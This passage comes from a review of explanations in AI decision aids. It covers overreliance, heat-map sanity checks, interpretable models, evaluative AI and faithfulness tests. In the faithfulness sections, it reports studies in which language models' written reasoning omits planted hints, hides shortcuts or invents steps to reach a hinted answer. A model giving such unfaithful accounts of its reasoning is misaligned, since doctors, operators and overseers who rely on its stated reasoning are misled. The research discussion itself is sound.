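The results that best fit this claim are those from Bansal and colleagues, the camouflaged-soldier task and the first of the 2025 experiments on unmanned vehicles. The maze results contradict it, because explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. The fact-checking study gives it little support. People used wrong verdicts slightly more when they saw reasons for the verdict and slightly less when they saw reasons for the certainty, but either difference could be due to chance. The clinicians' results don't fit the claim either, because heat maps did not make the biased predictions more damaging.

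So explanations sometimes persuade people, but not always. Whether they do may depend on what people would otherwise have believed. A student who has just seen the aid fail and is inclined to ignore it has more room to be persuaded than a fact-checker with the source documents open.

### Effort

A second account holds that people often don't use the explanation at all, because reading it is work. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simple version, let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *k* the chance that reading the explanation exposes an error the person would otherwise miss, *v* the value of avoiding that error and *t* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

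*p* × *k* × *v* > *t*.

The students choosing unmanned vehicles could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, or about 20 cents a mission. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time and the explanation exposes one in four of the errors they would otherwise miss, reading it earns them about one cent a mission, so they could reasonably skip it.

Students did skip the fuller display when they could. In both 2025 experiments, they could choose it during one block of missions, and doing so carried no penalty and no loading time. They chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, where about a quarter never chose it. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, as the account predicts. The account also explains why transparency helped with the less reliable of Gegoff and colleagues' aids, where *p* was higher, and why forcing people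 to think reduced overreliance even though the AI had not changed.

One result counts against effort as the explanation. Students knew that a mistake on a mission labelled high risk would cost them more of their bonus, but they chose the fuller display on 40% of those missions and 37% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps the extra money was too little to matter. Effort also can't explain why people who do look sometimes miss the error. In the space-capsule experiment described earlier, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

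### Verification

Fok and Weld (2023) propose a third account in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Finding the way through a maze, for example, may take minutes, but anyone can trace a line that someone else has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. The line serves as the explanation, and it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

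Most explanations do not help people check a model's answer. When a model labels a review positive and highlights the words that led to that label, the reader still has to judge the review. A heat map over a lung shows which areas influenced the model, but the clinician still has to decide whether there is pneumonia. On this account, explanations in Bansal's and Jabbour's studies failed because they did not help people check the answers, and better incentives would not have helped. The effort account, by contrast, predicts that people would benefit from almost any accurate explanation if they had enough reason to read it.

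The experiments with unmanned vehicles are harder to explain, because the bar graphs let students check the aid's arithmetic but helped them only to accept right advice, not to reject wrong advice. A likely reason is that accepting advice took less checking than rejecting it. If every symbol on the map was also on the graph and the sums were correct, the student could accept at once. A missing symbol revealed an error but didn't show whether the recommendation was wrong, because the researchers had deliberately included missions in which the aid made a mistake and still recommended the better vehicle. To find out, the student would have had to correct the score, apply the weights and compare the vehicles again, all within 25 or 30 seconds. No one has directly tested this inference from the design, but it would also explain why right decisions became faster.

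Even an explanation that people can check can therefore serve mostly to confirm the advice. To help people catch errors, a designer has to make an error's effect on the recommendation as easy to see as the error itself. In this task, the display might let the student add the missing rain and see whether the recommendation changes.

The three accounts are compatible, but verification is the most practical for designers to use. They can assess in advance whether an operator could use the explanation to check the answer in the time available. It is harder to predict whether operators will feel like reading an explanation or be impressed by it.

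The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are broadly consistent with this. Measures that improved appropriate reliance included cognitive forcing and second opinions. Explanations based on similar examples or important features had no clear effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Each finding comes from only a few experiments with different tasks, so these results are a rough guide. The maze results show that the type of explanation matters less than whether it suits the task.

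### From paid volunteers to trained operators

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who do not do the job in question. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay people, usually recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. The experiments on unmanned vehicles used students, who had about two hours to learn the task and carry it out.

Expertise should help in some ways. Trained operators can compare the explanation with what they already know, and they care more about the outcome than a study participant with 20 cents at stake. They also use the display long enough to learn what its graphs look like when something is wrong. Participants in the second 2025 experiment improved with practice, which suggests that short studies underestimate how much a display can help.

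Other differences, however, may make operators overrely on an aid more than students do, whatever the quality of the explanation. In these experiments, as in those on status and command displays, the aid was wrong far more often than operators' equipment usually is. In the inequality, *v* is very large for an operator but *p* is very small, and operators learn *p* from daily experience but don't experience *v* until an accident happens.

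Fewer studies have tested professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 nautical navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this among several studies of experts, including nuclear plant operators and soldiers, that generally found better performance with transparency. However, the navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, and people can understand a system's plan without noticing that it is bad. The best evidence on whether explanations help professionals notice bad advice is still the study of clinicians, whose training did not enable them to use the heat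 maps to avoid being misled by a biased model.

The clinicians in Jabbour's study worked through written cases with no patient to harm, so their results may not carry over to a ward either. A field study would avoid this problem, but if the aid is wrong once in a thousand times, it would take 50,000 decisions to observe 50 errors. Researchers can instead introduce errors deliberately in a simulator, as airlines and power companies already do with equipment faults. Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they should notice errors more easily than they would at work. An explanation that doesn't help them notice errors there is unlikely to help them on the job.

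## Does the explanation show how the advice was really produced?

In the experiments with unmanned vehicles, the display always described the aid correctly, even when the aid was wrong. When an AI aid writes its own rationale, the rationale may not show how the aid produced its advice, because the facts it cites may all be true but have had little effect on the advice.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation convinces people but may not be faithful. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

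### A scanner and a list of symptoms

Suppose a hospital X-rays most patients in its radiology department but uses a portable scanner for those too ill to leave their beds. The patients in bed have pneumonia more often, so an AI aid trained on the hospital's records gives a higher risk of pneumonia to any image from the portable scanner. The aid puts one man's risk at 60%. Its rationale lists his fever, his cough and a faint shadow on his left lung.

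All three findings are real. To see what they contributed, the developer runs the aid again on altered copies of the man's record, with these invented results:

| What the aid receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Everything | 60% |
| Everything except the fever, cough and shadow | 57% |
| Everything except the signs of the portable scanner | 22% |

The prediction depends mostly on the scanner, so the rationale is plausible but unfaithful.

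A doctor who believes the rationale will give the warning too much weight. Suppose the doctor has examined the man and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. If the warning were based on independent evidence in the image, and the aid gave such warnings three times as often for patients with pneumonia as for those without it, the doctor should raise the estimate to 75%. But this warning mostly reflects that the man was too ill to leave his bed, which the doctor already knew, so the estimate should stay near 50%. The doctor also can't tell from the rationale when the aid will fail. If the hospital starts using the portable scanner for routine checks, the aid will flag healthy people.

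In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could tell one hospital's portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy. The two groups had different rates of pneumonia, so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting the disease. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

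Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much a model can depend on such shortcuts. Their model for finding hip fractures scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar model trained to recognise the scanner scored 1.00. They then chose test images so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, recent falls, scanner and other details. The fracture model's score fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. Another group's model still scored 0.99 in a similar test, which suggests that not all models depend on shortcuts, although that test had fewer details to match.

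### Where the explanation comes from

MYCIN's rule trace came from the computation itself, so it couldn't cite a rule that had played no part.

A feature attribution comes from a separate calculation that approximates the model from outside. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it instead of the model. She uses "black box" to mean a model that people can't understand because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

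An approximation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's formula described a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS calculated them.

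A language model generates both the advice and the explanation as text. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped to produce it. Many models write their reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and this can affect the answer because each new word depends on the words before it. But the model can also use information that never appears in the written reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that added 36 and 59. Measurements of its internal activity showed that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method works and the answer was right, but the description left out the lookup.

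Researchers often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on a model's written reasoning as an account of how that model worked.

### Early tests on images

Heat maps were among the first explanations that researchers tested for faithfulness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a model's learned weights with random ones and drawing the map again. In a model that just multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, the weights are the explanation, so changing them should change the explanation. If randomizing a model's weights barely changes the map, the map wasn't showing what the model had learned.

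Some methods failed the randomisation test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), one method's heat map still showed the shape of a bird after researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Rudin points out that heat maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for two different answers can look nearly the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task, and that two methods passed a modified version. A heat map may therefore be informative for only some tasks.

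### Deleting what the rationale cites

Altering the records in the scanner example is a simple version of a deletion test, in which researchers remove a fact that the rationale cites, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six language models on 150 medical exam questions, removing concepts the models had cited in their explanations to see whether the answers changed. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Removing the facial features did not change the model's answer, but removing the heart defect did. Across all the questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and for symptoms the figure was 19.2%.

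More capable models did no better on a similar test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the models quote the words behind each step of their reasoning. Blacking out one quotation at a time changed the answer in about 10% of cases.

These figures probably make the rationales look less faithful than they are. Suppose a patient has five signs of a disease and any three would be enough to diagnose it. Deleting one sign would never change the answer, so a model that used all five would score zero. Deletions also changed right answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%), perhaps because the questions that models get right contain more evidence than is needed to answer them. Bolla and colleagues attribute this difference to shortcuts.

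Chance can have the opposite effect, making rationales look more faithful than they are. When the researchers repeated the same question without deleting anything, one of the six models gave a consistent answer only 73% of the time. Some answers that changed after a deletion might therefore have changed anyway, but the test would count them as signs of a faithful rationale. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also notes that a changed answer does not prove an explanation faithful. The model may have used the fact in a different way from the one it described.

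Removing all the cited evidence together avoids the problem of the five signs. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes an aid whose designers test whether the cited evidence as a whole affects the prediction, counting only changes of at least 0.10. They also adapt a test of whether the cited evidence is sufficient for the prediction. With the man's X-ray, removing the three findings lowered the risk by only 3 points, which is below a threshold of 10. The developer would learn from this that the rationale was wrong, but someone would still have to think of testing the scanner to find out that it was responsible.

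### Planting a hint

Researchers can avoid guessing what influenced a model's answer by introducing an influence themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "the correct answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete rationale should mention it.

Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023 in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues found that a similar pattern had almost no effect on the models they tested, so current models may no longer have this particular weakness.

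When a direct hint suggested a wrong answer, Afolabi's three models still chose it between 74% and 85% of the time. The table shows how often rationales mentioned hints in this and other tests. The 2025 figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which also tested 12 models that anyone can download.

| Models | Rationales that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 test) | 25% |
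| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 test) | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost none |
| Young's 12 reasoning models | 39.7% to 89.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Young counted only cases where the hint changed the answer, while the figure for Claude Opus 4.1 covers every wrong hint. Deciding whether a rationale "mentions" a hint also takes judgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

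Even so, the range among Young's models is too wide to come from classification alone, so an operator can't assume that one model's rationales are as faithful as another's. A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. An aid that shows only the final explanation could therefore omit an influence on the advice that the operator needs to know about.

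A colleague's note of "probable pneumonia" in a medical record could influence a decision aid in the same way as the hint "the correct answer is B". The aid could copy that diagnosis and justify it by citing the patient's symptoms. The doctor would then wrongly think that the colleague and the aid had reached the same diagnosis independently.

A rationale can also contain steps invented to reach the hinted answer. In another case from Barez and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented the steps as an ordinary derivation.

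Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since any short text leaves out most of what a model computes. In their experiments, many of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When they allowed more attempts, the hint appeared in more cases, up to 90%. For example, if each rationale had a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts would mention it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

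This is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but it is little help to an operator, who normally reads one rationale, not eight. An omission is harmless only if the missing factor wouldn't have changed the operator's decision, and the scanner would have changed it.

Other tests alter the reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes accordingly. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a model may just copy an answer written in the altered text, in which case the changed answer shows little about whether the model used the reasoning steps.

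Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for signs such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and arguing differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Progress in other respects does not guarantee more faithful reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that written reasoning had become a less dependable guide to the behaviour of its newest frontier model.

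### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's solution is to stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read directly. Her example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using three rules:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

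It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A computer found these rules by searching for the best short list. On data from a Florida county, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A judge can see at once that the rules ignore how serious the present crime is, and can consider that separately. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know that. Short models also reduce the chance of clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance.

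The more disputed part of Rudin's argument is that readable models are almost as accurate as complex ones. The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence for this, because COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published. She has better evidence from other work on predicting arrests, where simple and complex methods did about equally well.

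Recent results are mixed on whether readable models perform as well as black boxes. For predicting heart disease from survey answers, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for a readable model and 0.8430 to 0.8440 for four black boxes. The readable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the black boxes took more than 19 minutes. But in *XNNTab* (2025), a partly neural design did better than readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into categories, so a designer who finds one readable method inaccurate may do better with another.

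Rudin's claim is most convincing for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, though she believes designers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy. She also concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies have less to sell when a model is three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable alternative would be, so that people can compare the two on the task at hand instead of arguing about accuracy in general.

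Hatherley et al. (2025) argue in *Data over dialogue* that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real, at least in medicine, whereas Rudin calls it a myth. They think a hospital may have to choose between a more accurate aid that nobody can properly explain and a less accurate one that doctors can understand. They share Rudin's doubts about explanations produced afterwards, which add uncertainty to the model's output.

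### When an unfaithful rationale can still help

A doctor who opens the man's X-ray and sees a clear shadow has a reason to treat him for pneumonia, regardless of why the aid flagged him. The doctor has used the rationale as a suggestion about where to look. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it.

Checking the cited findings works only if the doctor can judge them without relying on the aid and they are strong enough to justify the decision. The rationale may also have left out evidence against the advice. For example, a shadow on an X-ray is probably an old scar if it also appeared on one taken two years ago, but a doctor who checked only the cited findings would miss that.

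An unfaithful rationale doesn't help a doctor judge whether new information undermines the advice. If the man's thermometer turns out to be faulty, the doctor would infer from the rationale that his risk is much lower than 60%, but the aid's prediction would hardly change. If someone mentions that he was X-rayed in bed only because the lift was broken, the doctor would have no reason to think this relevant, although it removes most of the basis for the warning.

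Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider a rationale that only omits a shortcut the model took to be useful if someone validates it. They call a rationale actively misleading when something other than its stated reasoning, such as a hint, determined the answer. Both kinds can look the same on the operator's screen.

The designers of the diabetes aid therefore check separately whether the cited values match the patient's record and whether they affect the prediction. A doctor can compare a value with the record in seconds. To find out whether the value affected the prediction, the developer or the hospital has to run the aid repeatedly on altered records before doctors start to rely on it.

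## Should an AI aid present evidence instead of a recommendation?

A doctor can use the findings that an aid points to even if the aid misdescribes how it reached its advice, so perhaps an aid should present the findings without the advice. This revives the old dispute over how far a machine should interpret data. Designers of cockpits and control rooms mostly compared showing a diagnosis with showing an instruction. In medicine, however, making the diagnosis is often the doctor's task, and an aid that leaves that task to the doctor has to present the findings without naming a diagnosis.

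### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always gives you an opinion and the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you plan to do and tells you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks that most AI aids are like Bluster and that many should be like Prudence, a design he calls "evaluative AI" or hypothesis-driven support.

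He complains that people tend to fixate on the option Bluster names, and that its explanations are one-sided, covering only the strengths of the recommended option and the weaknesses of the others. A doctor who favours another diagnosis can find out why the aid rejected it, but not what supports it.

Miller also argues that Prudence suits the way good decision-makers work. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

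More than 100 people answered a survey during one of his talks, and all but three preferred Prudence. As with the Delft pilots, that preference is weak evidence of which friend would help them more.

Miller's proposal is narrower than his paper's title suggests. He intends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is responsible for the result and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. The aid he proposes can also shorten the list of options, and he doesn't rule out recommendations, saying only that the aid need not "necessarily" make one.

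### One skin lesion, two displays

Miller illustrates the idea with a doctor diagnosing a mark on a patient's back. His prototype highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, the ones it rates as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads, the prototype lists the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it.

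Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on such a list with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*,

weight = log [ *P*(*x* if *h* is true) / *P*(*x* if *h* is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the doctor has narrowed the diagnosis to basal cell carcinoma or melanoma, a more dangerous cancer, and considers them equally likely before looking at the findings. The figures below are invented. The logarithms are base 2, so each point doubles or halves the odds.

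| Finding | Frequency in basal cell carcinoma compared with melanoma | Weight for basal cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Scarring | 8 times as common | +3 |
| Bleeding | Twice as common | +1 |
| Asymmetric shape | A quarter as common | −2 |
| Recent change of colour | Half as common | −1 |
| Total | | +1 |

If the findings are independent within each disease, the total of +1 means odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of basal cell carcinoma. An aid like Bluster would recommend that diagnosis and cite the scarring and bleeding. An aid like Prudence would show the four weights and no diagnosis.

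Now the patient mentions that the scar came from an old injury. A doctor with the table can set the scarring aside. The other three weights add up to −2, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of melanoma. A doctor with the recommendation can also discount the scarring, but the explanation's only other finding is the bleeding, which still favours basal cell carcinoma. Le and colleagues' method allows this kind of correction by letting a person multiply each weight by its importance, which here would be zero for the scarring.

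The doctor benefited from seeing the evidence against the diagnosis rather than from the lack of a recommendation. A designer could print "basal cell carcinoma, 67%" above the same table. Leaving out the recommendation may also make little difference, because a doctor who adds up the weights will get the aid's answer.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a public software tool that applies the method to images. Its demonstration shows evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

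### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues tested the proposal in two experiments with paid participants who had no special expertise. The task was to decide whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age and location, and each group also had help from an AI:

| Group | AI's predicted price range | Weights of evidence |
|---|---|---|
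| Recommendation | Shown | For the predicted range |
| Explanation only | Hidden | For the predicted range |
| Hypothesis-driven | Hidden | For all three ranges |

Participants divided 100% between the three ranges, and the scoring penalised confident mistakes. Someone who put 80% on an answer lost 0.04 points if it was right and 0.64 if it was wrong.

People with the hypothesis-driven display made more accurate decisions than those with a recommendation. They followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to answer incorrectly when it was right. They also underrelied on the AI less than the group that saw only an explanation. Withholding the recommendation therefore seems to work better when people can see the evidence for every option.

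The experiments can't show whether hiding the verdict helped, because the hypothesis-driven group also saw evidence about two more price ranges than the recommendation group did. A fourth group, given both the verdict and the evidence for all three ranges, would have separated the two effects. If that group had done best, the result would have supported showing more evidence and keeping the recommendation.

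Le and colleagues also report, based on participants' written comments, that people with the hypothesis-driven display concentrated more on the AI's evidence than on their own background knowledge. This casts some doubt on Miller's hope that such a display would make better use of human expertise. But these participants had little expertise to use, and an estate agent might have behaved differently.

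### Delaying the recommendation

An aid can also delay its recommendation, as in the cognitive forcing designs described earlier. Those designs reduced overreliance, but Miller notes that they did not significantly improve overall performance. He describes the delayed recommendation as Bluster pausing before giving an opinion, since the aid still gives no information about the other options.

Asking operators to decide before they see the advice gives them a judgment to compare with it, but they may then defend that judgment. Le and colleagues summarise studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. In a separate comparison, Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people who decided before seeing the advice and people who saw it immediately. Delaying the advice seems to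 reduce overreliance somewhat but increase underreliance, so whether it helps depends on how good the aid is.

In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, some doctors said that a list of a patient's unusual features would be useful only after they had formed their own impression. One would have given a patient the usual treatment first and thought harder about her heart rate only if she did not improve.

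### Splitting the advice by source

Many newer aids combine several kinds of data, such as scans, laboratory results and notes. An operator who trusts one source more than another may want to know what each suggests. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people what each source suggests helps them judge the combined advice.

The 240 participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but did not do it professionally. Each looked at 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers. The language model GPT-5.1 produced the advice in three separate runs, using the photographs in one, the specifications in another and both in the third.

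Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right for 12 of the 16 cars. Half also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. Within each half, half the participants received a short written explanation with every verdict they saw. This made four groups of 60:

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
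| Combined and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Across all groups, explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting the advice raised the acceptance of right advice by about the same amount, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both effects of splitting were statistically significant.

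Accuracy rose mainly because people agreed more often with an aid that was usually right. In the table, *d′* rises only from 0.31 for the plainest display to 0.38 for the fullest, so people became hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. Over the same range, *c* moves from −0.31 to −0.56, which means they became much more inclined to agree. Overall accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher with explanations, a difference that only just passed the planned statistical test, and 2.2 points higher with splitting, which did not pass.

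The effect of splitting came from the cars for which the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. For those cars, seeing the separate verdicts raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both.

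Showing participants that the separate verdicts disagreed changed almost nothing. They might have learned to use the disagreement if it had predicted errors, as it may in a real aid, and if they had been told after each car whether they were right. They were not given this feedback or rewarded for accuracy. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about the aid's reliability, but they have not tested this.

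The experiment doesn't directly test evaluative AI, because every participant saw a recommendation. The separate verdicts were also conclusions rather than evidence about the car. A participant who learned that the photographs suggested a fair price still didn't know which dent or worn seat to look at. The written explanations could mention such details, but each one gave reasons for the verdict it came with.

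### When the aid is better than the operator

If an aid is right more often than its operator, hiding its answer could make decisions worse. Every group in the used-car experiment did worse than the aid, which was right 75% of the time. Participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. With two possible answers and an aid this accurate, overriding it improves accuracy only if people are more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Participants were 1.4 times as likely to do so with the plainest display and 1.6 times as likely with the fullest. Because they were so poor at spotting the aid's errors, they would probably have done even worse without its recommendation, but the experiment had no group without the recommendation to confirm this.

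The problem extends beyond used cars. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Supporters of evaluative AI can reply that the buyers, unlike the doctor who knows where the scar came from, had no information beyond the photographs and specifications that the aid also had. The house-price experiments also show that people can become more accurate without seeing a recommendation, at least if they get more evidence instead.

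Another reply is that if operators do best by always obeying the aid, there is little reason to have them sign off on each decision. An organisation that believes they do should automate the decisions and take responsibility for the errors itself. If it wants a person to take responsibility, that person needs evidence on which to base a judgement.

Both replies support showing the evidence, but neither is a reason to hide a good recommendation from an operator who also has that evidence. They don't establish whether the recommendation should appear above the evidence, later or not at all. Hiding it is easiest to justify when the operator often has information that the aid lacks, or when nobody has measured the aid's accuracy on similar cases.

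### How evidence steers a decision

An aid that gives only evidence still has to choose which evidence to give. Miller's prototype removes four of the seven diagnoses from the doctor's immediate attention. If the right one is among them, the doctor may never ask about it. Filtering alarms carries the same risk. A recommendation would remove even more, however, leaving only one of the seven diagnoses in view.

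Sivaraman and colleagues treat every item on an aid's screen as a "reasoning cue" that can influence a decision, whether or not it is a recommendation. They observed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then tested displays built from eight kinds of cue, including a risk score, a comparison of risk under different treatments, and how often other doctors had chosen a treatment for similar patients.

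Some of the cues worked much like advice. Twelve doctors considered diuretics for the man with too much fluid after seeing them mentioned, and nine prescribed them, although his actual doctors had not. Nobody knows which decision was better for him, but the display clearly changed what doctors did, sometimes without recommending anything.

Doctors also backed away from a plan when they saw that few others had chosen it. One wanted to stop giving fluids and start diuretics, saw that almost nobody had done so, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. The figure accurately reflected what doctors usually do, but it didn't measure whether the treatment works.

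Other doctors felt reassured when the aid showed no significant difference in deaths between two treatments, and went ahead with the one they normally used. The comparison included only 100 similar patients, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Open recommendations influenced doctors less than one might expect. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to take the same man off one of his two blood-pressure drugs agreed with it, but most doctors using other displays also favoured stopping the drug. Doctors rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment unless it made them think of a new reason to follow it. One doctor rejected advice to withhold a drug and, while explaining why, arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease.

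An AI aid's recommendation can prompt a doctor to think, and the doctor can at least see that it is a recommendation, whereas a neutral-looking statistic can take the place of the doctor's own thinking.

An aid that presents evidence instead of a recommendation still steers its users, because a screen has to show some things before others. Designers can't eliminate this steering, but they can reduce it by making it easy to open the options the aid has set aside and by showing how the aid chose the evidence.

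### The cost of weighing evidence

Miller concedes that his design is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The design would be useless for a collision warning, which leaves no time to read evidence. Even when there is no deadline, reading takes effort, and an aid can affect how much people read.

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments on this question, with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options by revealing facts about them one at a time, and decided when to stop. Two groups had a chatbot that summarised their notes and then prompted them to say what they still needed to know. It gave one group the gist, meaning the main differences between the options, and repeated the exact details to the other. A third group had no chatbot. The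 facts appeared with the most important first, with the most important delayed, or in random order.

In the second, better controlled experiment, people chose the better option more often with the chatbot, especially when the facts came in random order. Summaries of the gist and summaries with exact details were about equally good overall, but the gist helped more when the order was random and made people more confident in the information. People began 31% of searches by systematically comparing the options when given exact details, compared with 11% when given the gist.

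Quan and Chin expected the gist to help people stop at the right time, but it made no significant difference in either experiment. In the second, 44.4% of people with the gist stopped within the ideal range, compared with 41.7% of those with exact details. The chatbot worked only from the participants' own notes, so these results may not apply to an aid that selects the evidence itself.

The second experiment deducted 3 points for each fact people read and awarded 50 for choosing the better option. The researchers estimated that people with the chatbot read about nine more facts per decision, which lost them 28 points. Their chance of choosing correctly rose by about 18 percentage points, which gained them an average of 9 points. They therefore made better decisions but scored lower overall, leaving aside a small bonus for identifying the most important facts.

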